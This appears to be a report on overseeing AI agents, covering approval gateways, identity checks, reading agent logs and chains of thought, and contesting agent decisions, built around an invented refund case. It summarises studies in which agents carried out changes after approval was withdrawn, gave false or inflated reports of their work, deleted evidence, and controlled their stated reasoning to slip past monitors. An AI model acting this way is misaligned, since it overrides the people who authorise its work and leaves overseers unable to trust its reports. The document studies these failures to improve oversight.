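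An agent is a poor substitute for these checks. Santos-Grueiro told agents to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through the task. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. The agents had no way to see some of the withdrawals and altered conditions, but their tools could have revealed 14 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. With a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in only 1 run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

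Agents are also less likely to retry a blocked action when the software tells them specifically why it was blocked. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with four small models, agents retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when they were told only that a version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The gateway should therefore send the agent the order number and the time of the clerk's refund, and keep blocking the old batch whatever the agent does next.

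### Waiting for an answer

The manager may take hours or days to respond. A restart could lose the pending batch if it exists only in a running program's memory, so the software should save the proposal and the point at which to resume, then shut the agent down. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* documents a commercial service that can hold a task this way for months. In its expense claim example, the service sends a reminder after four hours without a response and passes the claim to a manager after 24.

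*Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), a draft proposal for a technical standard, points out that people may reply late or more than once, correct an earlier reply, delegate the decision or become unreachable. If the manager approves the refunds and then writes "wait, hold these", the software has to link the second message to the same batch and hold the refunds before it pays any.

The request itself also goes out of date during a long wait. In the refund case, the 30 minutes start when the manager approves, but a request first opened on Friday still describes Wednesday's orders. The gateway should refresh the list before showing it, or the manager may approve a batch that fails its recheck a moment later.

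If nobody answers in time, the batch should stay blocked. Silence could mean that the manager agrees, that the message went to the wrong inbox, or that the manager has doubts and is looking into them. Treating silence as consent would let the agent act when nobody was overseeing it. UT Austin's lecture has a rule against treating "operator unavailable" as permission, and AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends arranging in advance who decides when the usual reviewer is away.

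Waiting for approval can also do harm, for example by delaying the block on a card that an agent has detected as stolen. The company should decide beforehand which limited emergency actions the agent may take alone and list them in the mandate. UT Austin also suggests an emergency route for people, with a stronger identity check, detailed logging and a review afterwards.

### Proving who approved

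The gateway can confirm the manager's identity in several ways. The simplest is a click by someone already signed in. A stronger method is a passkey, a secret key on a phone, computer or security device that signs a response when the user approves. A biometric check compares a face or fingerprint with a stored record.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in click | Someone or something used the manager's session | Whether the manager was at the computer |
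| Passkey | Someone used the manager's device, and may have entered a PIN or passed a fingerprint check | Whether the screen showed the real batch |
| Biometric check | The face or fingerprint matched the manager's | Whether it came from a live person who meant to approve |

Passkeys use a web standard called WebAuthn, whose third version became an official recommendation in August 2026. Gervais explains that WebAuthn distinguishes a touch, which shows that somebody is there, from verification with a PIN, password or biometric. A system that uses biometrics also needs evidence that the sample came from a living person at that moment, because an attacker could replay a recording. The US standards agency NIST adds that a camera can capture someone's face during ordinary use, so the person must also do something deliberate, such as tap a button.

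A deliberate tap still shows only that the manager meant to confirm their identity. To connect the tap to the refunds, the system has to include the batch's fingerprint in what the device signs and make sure the screen showed the same batch. European payment rules already require something similar for many online payments. The payer must be told the amount and the recipient, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. General-purpose passkeys have no widely used equivalent. According to *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), another draft proposal, WebAuthn once had two extensions for confirming transactions, but its second version removed them.

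Even the strongest identity check can't show that the manager understood the request, approved it freely or made a good decision. If the finance manager passes a perfect face scan and approves the 460 refunds in reading B, the company still loses 1,680 dollars. The gateway must also check whether the manager is allowed to approve refunds.

#### The status of HAPS

The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) is an attempt to standardise the link between a person and an approved action. iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, published it in September 2026 and calls it experimental. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* reports that anyone can use it under an open licence and that it comes with test data and partial example code. It doesn't require biometrics, so a company could use another kind of proof.

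On October 22, iProov launched what it describes as the first service to follow the specification. iProov says the service shows a named approver the exact action, checks that a real person is present, and issues a signed, single-use credential for that action. If the amount or destination changes, the company says, the credential no longer matches and the gateway blocks the action. iProov has invited others to adopt HAPS, including at an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

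HAPS is therefore one company's proposal and not yet an established standard. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two competing products that take other approaches. One uses passkeys, and the other combines biometric approval with a verified identity. There isn't yet a settled definition of an approval record either. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, a July 2026 draft, notes that several formats for recording agents' actions reserve a place for "the human authorization" but don't define what belongs there. Until the industry agrees on a definition, a company that buys an approval product can test it by approving an action, changing one detail and checking that the product blocks the changed action.

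## Judging the agent's record of steps and its stated reasoning

Even when an approval covers only one exact batch, its value depends on the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a batch or accept finished work may want to know how the agent arrived at it. But the agent itself wrote much of the material that could show this.

### Three kinds of evidence

An agent's run can leave a system record, a report and a chain of thought. The system record contains the tool calls that the software ran and the results that came back. The report is what the agent tells people about its work, including progress notes and the closing message. The chain of thought is the text the model writes while reasoning. In the invented refund case, they might look like this:

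| Evidence | Example | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System record | The database query and its 460 results | Which calls the software sent and what came back | Whether the query matched what the employee meant |
| Agent's report | "I found 460 customers who were charged twice" | That the agent made this claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Chain of thought | "Same amount, same day, so these are duplicates" | That the model wrote this text | Whether this is why it chose the rule |

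The system record is the best evidence of what happened. The report comes next, because someone can compare its claims with the record. The chain of thought comes last, because the wholesaler has no record that would confirm why a model chose an answer. Still, if the model wrote "these might be separate orders", the manager has a good reason to look further, but the manager can't conclude anything from the absence of such a remark.

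The record of steps is reliable evidence only if the agent can't edit it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested coding agents on projects where a planted file had the same name as a software module, so a program could load the wrong one and run hidden code. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of a risk in 46 of them but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. Some of those reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had. The files remaining at the end were also unreliable evidence, because agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the marker that the code had left.

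A reviewer's screen often mixes the agent's plan, its report and the log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log, which consists of the tool calls it executed. A line such as "Added three items to cart" may look like a log entry when it is the agent's description of what it did. For each important line, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent wrote it or another system returned it.

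### When a report claims too much

The simplest false report contradicts a result the agent has already received. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of how agents go wrong without being attacked, gives an example in which three files upload and two fail, but the agent reports that all five uploaded. Such reports are fairly common among the problems that developers notice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions. It also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from sub-agents without verifying them.

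In other reports, the agent describes something it really did but claims a broader result than that action established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a software plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin normally connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin still hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have described the test and said that the real connection still needed to be checked.

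The refund agent could make the same mistake. A reviewer can check "The payment provider accepted 460 refunds" against the provider's records. Those records aren't enough to confirm "Everyone we charged twice has their money back", which also depends on whether the selection rule found every customer who was charged twice.

Newer models may misreport less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final reports, such as claims about checks the model hadn't done. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the results don't show how often this happens in normal use.

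### Too long to read, too short to check

Reading an agent's full log is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which five agents divide up the work. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two names, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

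Someone who reads the whole log might still not learn why the agents chose a tool, dropped a constraint or treated one agent's answer as authoritative. Passi and Singh add that the relevant records are often scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and other parts of the system.

A summary saves time by omitting details, which may include the faulty step. "Found the duplicate charges, listed them and prepared refunds" accurately summarises the refund agent's work under either reading. The mistake is in one line of the database query, which looks like a technical detail. An agent summarising its own work is also unlikely to highlight a step it never recognised as doubtful.

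### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's work and whether a better display helps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit its plan. It displays the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

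#### The existing display

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, save all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers in an alphabetical list, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

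Many of the errors were easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Some participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

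Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as correct. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the participants who noticed this differed on how to handle it. Another participant received five of six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

#### Three shorter designs

For the second study, the researchers built three designs that showed a finished run in shorter form. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the designs, then judged whether the answer was correct. They could also open the full trace. Each design came with three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

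| Design | What it showed | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

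People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since an outline can look sound even when the agent carried out one of its steps badly. The specification drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet, but some participants found it confusing without the surrounding process. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design.

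Each design had different questions, so the specification may have done better partly because its questions were easier. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study.

#### The final interface

The third study had 12 new participants and used an interface built around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A list of assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking on an item took the participant to the relevant text and highlighted screenshot in the full trace, and other links opened the original websites.

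Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each answer.

The researchers reported differences between the interfaces as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = c × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

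The standard deviation measures how much individual results typically vary, and c is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

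| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgments | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed it, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

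The new interface therefore seemed to help people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface. The researchers, who had prepared its checklist by hand from the agent's own account, suspect that the green ticks contributed. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a tick beside it, which could make the claim look independently checked.

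All of these estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The range for finding errors faster includes zero, so the apparent improvement could be chance. The range for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't rule out a useful improvement. The range for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and the estimate is based on 11 judgments per interface. The calculation also treats each judgment as independent, although the same person could contribute more than one.

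The tasks were questions with right and wrong answers, and participants checked the agent's work after the run. Because they could search the web, many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences in results between the interfaces. People checking routine work might put in less effort. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people overlook errors than of how much any one design helps.

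### What a chain of thought can reveal

If a summary hides the faulty step, a reviewer might look for it in the model's stated reasoning. The value of that reasoning depends partly on whether it is faithful, meaning that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and whether it is monitorable, meaning that a person or program reading it can detect what the model is doing. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats these as separate claims. Reasoning that leaves out part of the computation might still reveal a plan to cheat, for example, and a faithful account is of little use if nobody can follow it.

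Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
- Writing the text may help the model compute the answer even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter parts of the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
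- The model may hide information in its choice or order of words. Researchers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

No single test detects all three. To check the refund agent for the first, the wholesaler could add "finance expects about 460 refunds" to the request. If the agent then switched from reading A to reading B, but its chain of thought covered only matching dates and amounts, the chain of thought would have left out a cause of the choice.

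#### From the 2025 tests to GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, Guan and colleagues built a set of tests in which one model performs a task and a second model tries to work out what the first one did. They followed two OpenAI models through training and found that, on average, the models did not become materially harder to monitor. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter and less informative.

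OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on September 3, 2026, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at greater length.

Length wasn't the only factor. In a test involving a patient's opinion, added material changed Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that material. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning could have missed an influence that the answer mentioned.

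Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote while reasoning. OpenAI told models, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate between upper and lower case in their reasoning. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated question correctly.

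Astra can write a harmless-looking chain of thought on request, so a reviewer can take less reassurance from one. This doesn't show that Astra routinely hides its reasons. The evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Astra also broke fewer restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

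Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remained readable and informative. Anthropic's tests still find some unfaithful reasoning, though more powerful models do better. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much to compare their results directly.

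#### What a reviewer should do with it

The chain of thought is still useful despite these weaknesses. Across OpenAI's ordinary monitoring tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than those that could see only actions. In tests where the model tried to conceal sabotage, monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that could read only its reasoning. An organisation that can inspect both should do so.

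The wholesaler may not have that choice. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to keep raw chains of thought private, since these can contain dangerous information and competitors could train models on them. The manager could ask the agent to explain itself afterwards, but the explanation would be another report from the agent. Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor substitute for an audit, because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

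### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

The simplest independent check is to open the source. An aquarium's price page can show that the agent guessed a price, and the orders database can show that two charges belong to different orders. But the agent may not have used all of a genuine source. In the recipe task, the agent often opened a page with a visible heading for appetizers but didn't scroll down to the examples.

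A reviewer can also recompute totals, provided the calculation starts from the original data. Multiplying 460 refunds by 35 dollars gives 16,100 dollars, the total the agent reports under reading B, but this confirms only the agent's arithmetic. If finance runs its own query for orders with two settled charges, it will find 412, which is 48 fewer and shows that the agent used a different rule.

Recomputing an agent's result independently can fail to expose a bad method. In the laboratory case that Passi and Singh describe, the agent took one fruit fly with a large amount of labelled data and duplicated its values for the rest of the group. The result was right by chance, so a researcher who recomputed the correct averages would have found no problem. The duplication was visible only in the agent's steps.

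A second set of data can expose a result that was right by chance. Suppose three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, and an agent calculating their average speed uses only the middle fly. It reports 10, which is correct. If the fastest fly moved at 18 instead, the average would be 12, but the agent would still report 10. Researchers could also count how many flies contributed to the result.

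Experts can use their knowledge of a field to check whether a result makes sense. In another task at the same lab, an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher began with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, the researcher can tell that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's code.

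Some errors wouldn't show that sign. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible, so the researcher would need to compare a few labels with the original frames to find the error.

In the refund case, a customer who was charged twice for one order should have received one parcel, while a customer who ordered twice should have received two. A warehouse worker could therefore recognise the 48 repeat orders from the shipping records without knowing anything about the agent.

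### Five minutes with the refund batch

Suppose nobody has asked the employee about repeat orders, and the agent has taken reading B. The finance manager opens a request for 460 refunds totalling 16,100 dollars and has five minutes to review it. A sensible order would be:

1. **Minute one: the request and the rule.** The manager reads the employee's original words, then the selection rule taken from the query itself. It selects any two equal charges to one customer on one day. The manager asks whether an ordinary purchase could match that rule and realises that a repeat order could.
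2. **Minute two: an independent count.** The manager runs finance's saved query for two settled charges on one order. It returns 412, which is 48 fewer than the agent's list.
3. **Minute three: the disputed cases.** The manager opens five of the 48 in the orders database and shipping records. Each has two order numbers and two parcels.
4. **Minute four: earlier repayments.** The manager checks the company's bank records for transfers to customers on the list. The payment provider wouldn't have a record of the ones the clerk made on Tuesday.
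5. **Minute five: the agent's account.** The manager looks through the report, and the chain of thought if it is available, for doubts, exceptions and failed calls. Reassuring statements don't count as evidence.

If the two counts had matched, the manager could have spent the third minute on borderline cases and a few chosen at random. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, many participants accepted wrong answers because the process sounded reasonable, so the agent's account comes last. None of these studies tested this order, and it works only if the wholesaler has already prepared the query and the links to its records. Without them, the manager should leave the batch blocked until there is time for a proper check.

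The manager can't tell from the difference of 48 which reading the employee meant, because finance's query uses its own definition of a double charge. But the manager can now hold the batch and ask her, "These 48 customers placed two orders and received two parcels. Did you mean to refund them?"

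## Challenging and revising the agent's interpretation

If the employee in the invented refund case answers no, she has challenged the agent's interpretation. Her answer settles what she meant by "charged twice", because only she knows that. It wouldn't settle every dispute about the batch, since the company's bank records could prove her wrong if she also said that nobody had repaid these customers yet.

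### Who can settle a challenge

A person can dispute a fact, a rule, someone's authority or the meaning of a request. Each kind of challenge needs different evidence and often a different person to settle it.

| Challenge | Example in the refund case | Evidence | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "I didn't mean repeat orders" | The request, its purpose and the employee's answer | The employee |
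| Fact | "We already repaid some of these customers" | Bank records | The clerk, or anyone who can check the records |
| Rule | "We don't refund charges that a bank is already reversing" | The written refund policy | Whoever is responsible for the policy |
| Authority | "Support staff can't approve this" | The mandate and the approval record | The finance department |

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, also argue that different disagreements need different responses. Uncertainty about a fact calls for an inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. They criticise systems in which several models debate for a fixed number of rounds or decide by majority vote, because the result may not show which evidence supports the answer.

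An objection can be as ambiguous as a request. A user who says "These are separate orders" might be disputing a fact or the agent's interpretation of the request. If the agent assumes the user is disputing a fact, it could look up the order numbers, confirm that they differ and still keep the proposed refunds, since reading B covers separate orders. The agent should therefore state what it will change before it continues, for example "I will remove all 48 pairs with different order numbers".

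Some disagreements are about priorities, and no record can settle them. The head of customer service might want to refund the 48 customers as a gesture of goodwill, while finance might not want to spend the 1,680 dollars. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people can legitimately rank values differently, and that combining their views into one recommendation can hide whose priorities won. The agent should show both positions and leave the decision to the person named in the mandate.

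### Six ways to respond

A reviewer who finds a problem can respond in several ways, which differ in how much of the mistake they remove.

| Move | In the refund case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Refuse the batch | The agent may propose the same list again |
| Reject with a reason | Refuse it and write "these are separate orders" | The agent has to work out what to change |
| Edit the plan | Add a step that compares order numbers | Other steps may still use the old definition |
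| Correct a premise | Replace the definition of a double charge | Someone has to find everything that relied on it |
| Take over | Have finance select and send the refunds itself | The agent's notes may still contain the mistake |
| Escalate | Pass the dispute to the head of finance | The work waits, and the new reviewer needs the background |

When the priority is to stop a payment, the reviewer can simply reject it and explain why afterwards. If the agent has misread something, correcting the mistaken premise usually removes the most errors. Taking over makes sense when the agent has already failed to follow a correction. Reviewers can escalate disputes that they lack the authority or knowledge to settle.

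Editing a plan can also introduce errors, because a step that looks unnecessary may be important. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) describes an automated critic that suggested a more efficient version of a valid plan. The model followed the suggestion and skipped a necessary data-processing step. A manager could make the same mistake by deleting a step that compares order numbers because the list already looks complete.

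### Contestable AI

Researchers use the term contestable AI for systems that let people challenge their outputs. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such systems by what people can contest, who can contest it, and how. In the refund case, the employee might contest the selection rule by supplying a new definition. A comment box that has no effect on the refunds wouldn't make the system contestable.

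*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that lets people challenge a conclusion by editing the arguments for and against it. A language model suggests these arguments, and a separate program calculates whether the conclusion holds. Each argument links to its source text so that a person can check it. When someone adds, removes or changes an argument, the program recalculates everything connected to it.

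Their medical example starts with two arguments for prescribing a drug: the patient's symptoms match a condition, and the drug treats that condition well. A physician then adds a contraindication, a reason for this patient to avoid the drug. The program recalculates and may recommend an alternative. It applies the same rule to every argument, so the result doesn't depend on how the language model responds to the physician's objection.

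### One refund as a set of weighted arguments

The formal version of this idea is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support or attack one another, and "quantitative" means that each has a numerical strength. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, define such a framework as ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where:

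- A is a finite set of arguments.
- R⁻ is the set of attacks, each a pair in which one argument counts against another.
- R⁺ is the set of supports, each a pair in which one argument counts in favour of another. No pair can be both an attack and a support.
- τ gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before other arguments affect it.

A further rule then calculates each argument's final strength. Dejl and colleagues use one called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the strengths of all the attackers, v₁ to vₙ:

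attack = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporters in the same way. If an argument has no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding total is zero. For an argument with base score b, the final strength is then:

- b + (1 − b) × (support − attack), if support is greater
- b − b × (attack − support), if attack is greater
- b, if they are equal

Suppose the wholesaler's agent applies this to one of its 460 refunds. The claim is "we should refund this customer", with a neutral base score of 0.5. One argument supports it with a strength of 0.8: the customer paid two equal charges on one day. Another attacks it: the charges may belong to separate orders. The agent hasn't examined the order numbers, so it gives this argument only 0.3. Support exceeds attack by 0.5, so the claim's strength is

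0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

The reviewer then shows that the charges have two different order numbers, and the attacker rises to 0.95. Attack now exceeds support by 0.15, and the claim falls to

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 0.425.

If the agent proposes refunds only for claims that score above 0.5, it no longer proposes this refund. Yin and Potyka write the rule in a different form that gives the same two results. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.425 doesn't mean that the customer has a 42.5% chance of deserving a refund.

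The reviewer can raise the attacker's score directly or add the order numbers as a new argument that supports the attacker. A new argument with a strength of 0.93 would have almost the same effect, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.93 is about 0.95. Adding the argument is better for later auditors because they can see why the score changed.

More detailed frameworks also give each attack and support a weight. Yin, Potyka and colleagues explain that changing a base score adjusts how strongly someone believes an argument, while changing a weight adjusts how relevant the argument is. This separates the two meanings of "these are separate orders". If the employee had meant reading B, the order numbers would be correct but irrelevant, so the attack would have a weight of zero. The claim would then rise to 0.9, however certain the reviewer was about the order numbers.

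### Correcting one case or every later case

In the calculation above, the reviewer corrected one refund. The other 47 repeat orders would keep their scores of 0.75 unless the reviewer corrected each one or changed the rule that produced those scores. Dejl and colleagues call a correction to one case "local contestability". With "global contestability", a correction to one case can also improve decisions about others.

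ArgEval is an experimental system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and prepares a general set of arguments for each treatment, along with the conditions under which each argument applies. For each patient, software removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and calculates a score from the rest. Because every patient's score comes from the same general arguments, changing an argument affects every patient to whom it applies.

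The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. In one test, they chose a version with moderate performance and corrected its recommendations for one patient. It had ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy, above a suitable drug. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy. The arguments about surgery were already right, but the system hadn't detected that the tumour's location ruled out an operation, so the researchers clarified two descriptions it used to read patients' records.

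Across all the invented patients, the share of recommendations that matched the expected answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. The same language model scored almost the same without an argument framework (87.75%), so the main benefit was that a person could find and correct the cause of a mistake. Researchers made the changes, and the expected answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The patients also differed in only a few characteristics, so one correction could more easily help many of them. The study doesn't show how well busy doctors would find and correct mistakes with real patients.

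A correction to a general rule can also spread a mistake to every case that uses the rule. Before any corrections, ArgEval's accuracy ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the model and settings, and Dejl and colleagues suggest that flaws in the general arguments affected every case that used them. Suppose the wholesaler in the refund case permanently excludes any pair of charges with different order numbers. If a website fault later splits single purchases into two orders and charges the full price for both, the agent would wrongly refuse refunds to the affected customers.

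The employee can therefore settle what she meant on Wednesday, but the person responsible for the refund policy should approve any permanent rule. Before saving the rule, the wholesaler could test it on past batches to see which refunds would change.

### What the numbers leave open

The calculation is precise, but the base scores may be guesses. In ArgEval, a language model supplies them. In the refund example, the attacker's score has to exceed 0.8 to bring the claim below 0.5. If the reviewer had raised the attacker's score to only 0.75, the claim would have scored 0.525, and the agent would still have proposed the refund. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, say it is unclear whether the rankings from existing methods stay stable when scores change slightly.

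The number of arguments also affects the result. Under DF-QuAD, ten supporters with a strength of 0.3 each combine to about 0.97, which outweighs an attacker with a strength of 0.95. If the agent restates one weak point in ten ways, the formula counts it as ten separate reasons, so a reviewer has to merge the duplicates.

People can also choose weights to get the result they want. Yin, Potyka and colleagues present a method for finding weights that produce a desired strength. This helps someone adapt a film recommender to their tastes, but a manager could use the same method to justify a decision they had already made. The system should record who changed each weight and what evidence they gave.

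Dejl and colleagues describe the arguments as a faithful explanation because ArgEval calculates its recommendation from them. The arguments don't explain why the language model proposed them or chose a score of 0.3. If an agent chooses its refunds another way and writes the arguments afterwards, changing the arguments may not affect the payments. The wholesaler would need to generate the refund list from the calculation.

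The framework also omits any argument that nobody has thought of. An agent that has settled on reading B may never list separate orders as a reason against a refund. Yin, Miller and colleagues favour showing people several competing hypotheses, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation and its justification. In the refund example, the hypotheses would be the two readings.

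### How a revision has to travel

After the employee corrects the definition, the old one may still affect other parts of the work. Suppose that finance had approved the batch of 460 under reading B, and the agent had split it between two sub-agents and saved its selection rule for next month. Another agent has drafted 460 apology emails. Nobody has sent any refunds or emails yet. A full revision would go as follows:

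1. **Stop the old batch.** The gateway blocks all 460 refunds while the agent revises its work.
2. **Replace the premise.** A double charge now means two settled charges for one order. The record names the employee's answer as the source.
3. **Find what relied on it.** The software follows its recorded links to the query, the list, the total, the sub-agents' instructions, the emails and the saved rule, and marks them all invalid. It keeps information with a separate basis, such as the customers' addresses.
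4. **Cancel the approval.** The approval covers one exact batch, so nobody can use it for the new one. But it still matches the old batch, and a sub-agent with the old list could try to use it.
5. **Correct the copies.** The agent replaces its saved rule and the email list. The sub-agents lose permission to refund their 230 charges each.
6. **Plan again.** The new query returns 412 refunds totalling 14,420 dollars. After finance approves them, each sub-agent receives permission for 206.
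7. **Check for leftovers.** The software searches the pending calls, notes and emails for the 48 excluded charges.

Step 3 works only if the agent's software recorded what each item relied on when the agent created it. *PACMI* (2026) traces this idea to the truth maintenance systems that Doyle described in 1979, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons failed. Current agent memories often lack this feature. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) compares its own system with six others, none of which is described as able to identify everything affected by a withdrawn premise.

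In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such records. In their simulated conversations, an agent published software packages and other objects after checking that they were safe. One library passed because it used a model whose security key was valid. Twenty-two chat sessions later, a notice cancelled the key but didn't mention the library, so the agent's memory still listed the library as having passed.

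With an ordinary memory that stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the objects that had a problem in one of their dependencies. The researchers' system, Tether, records these dependencies and withdraws a stored result when any of them fails. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of such objects and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. But when users described the dependencies in a different conversation from the check, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of them. An agent should therefore record the reason for a conclusion at the same time as the conclusion.

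#### How much to redo

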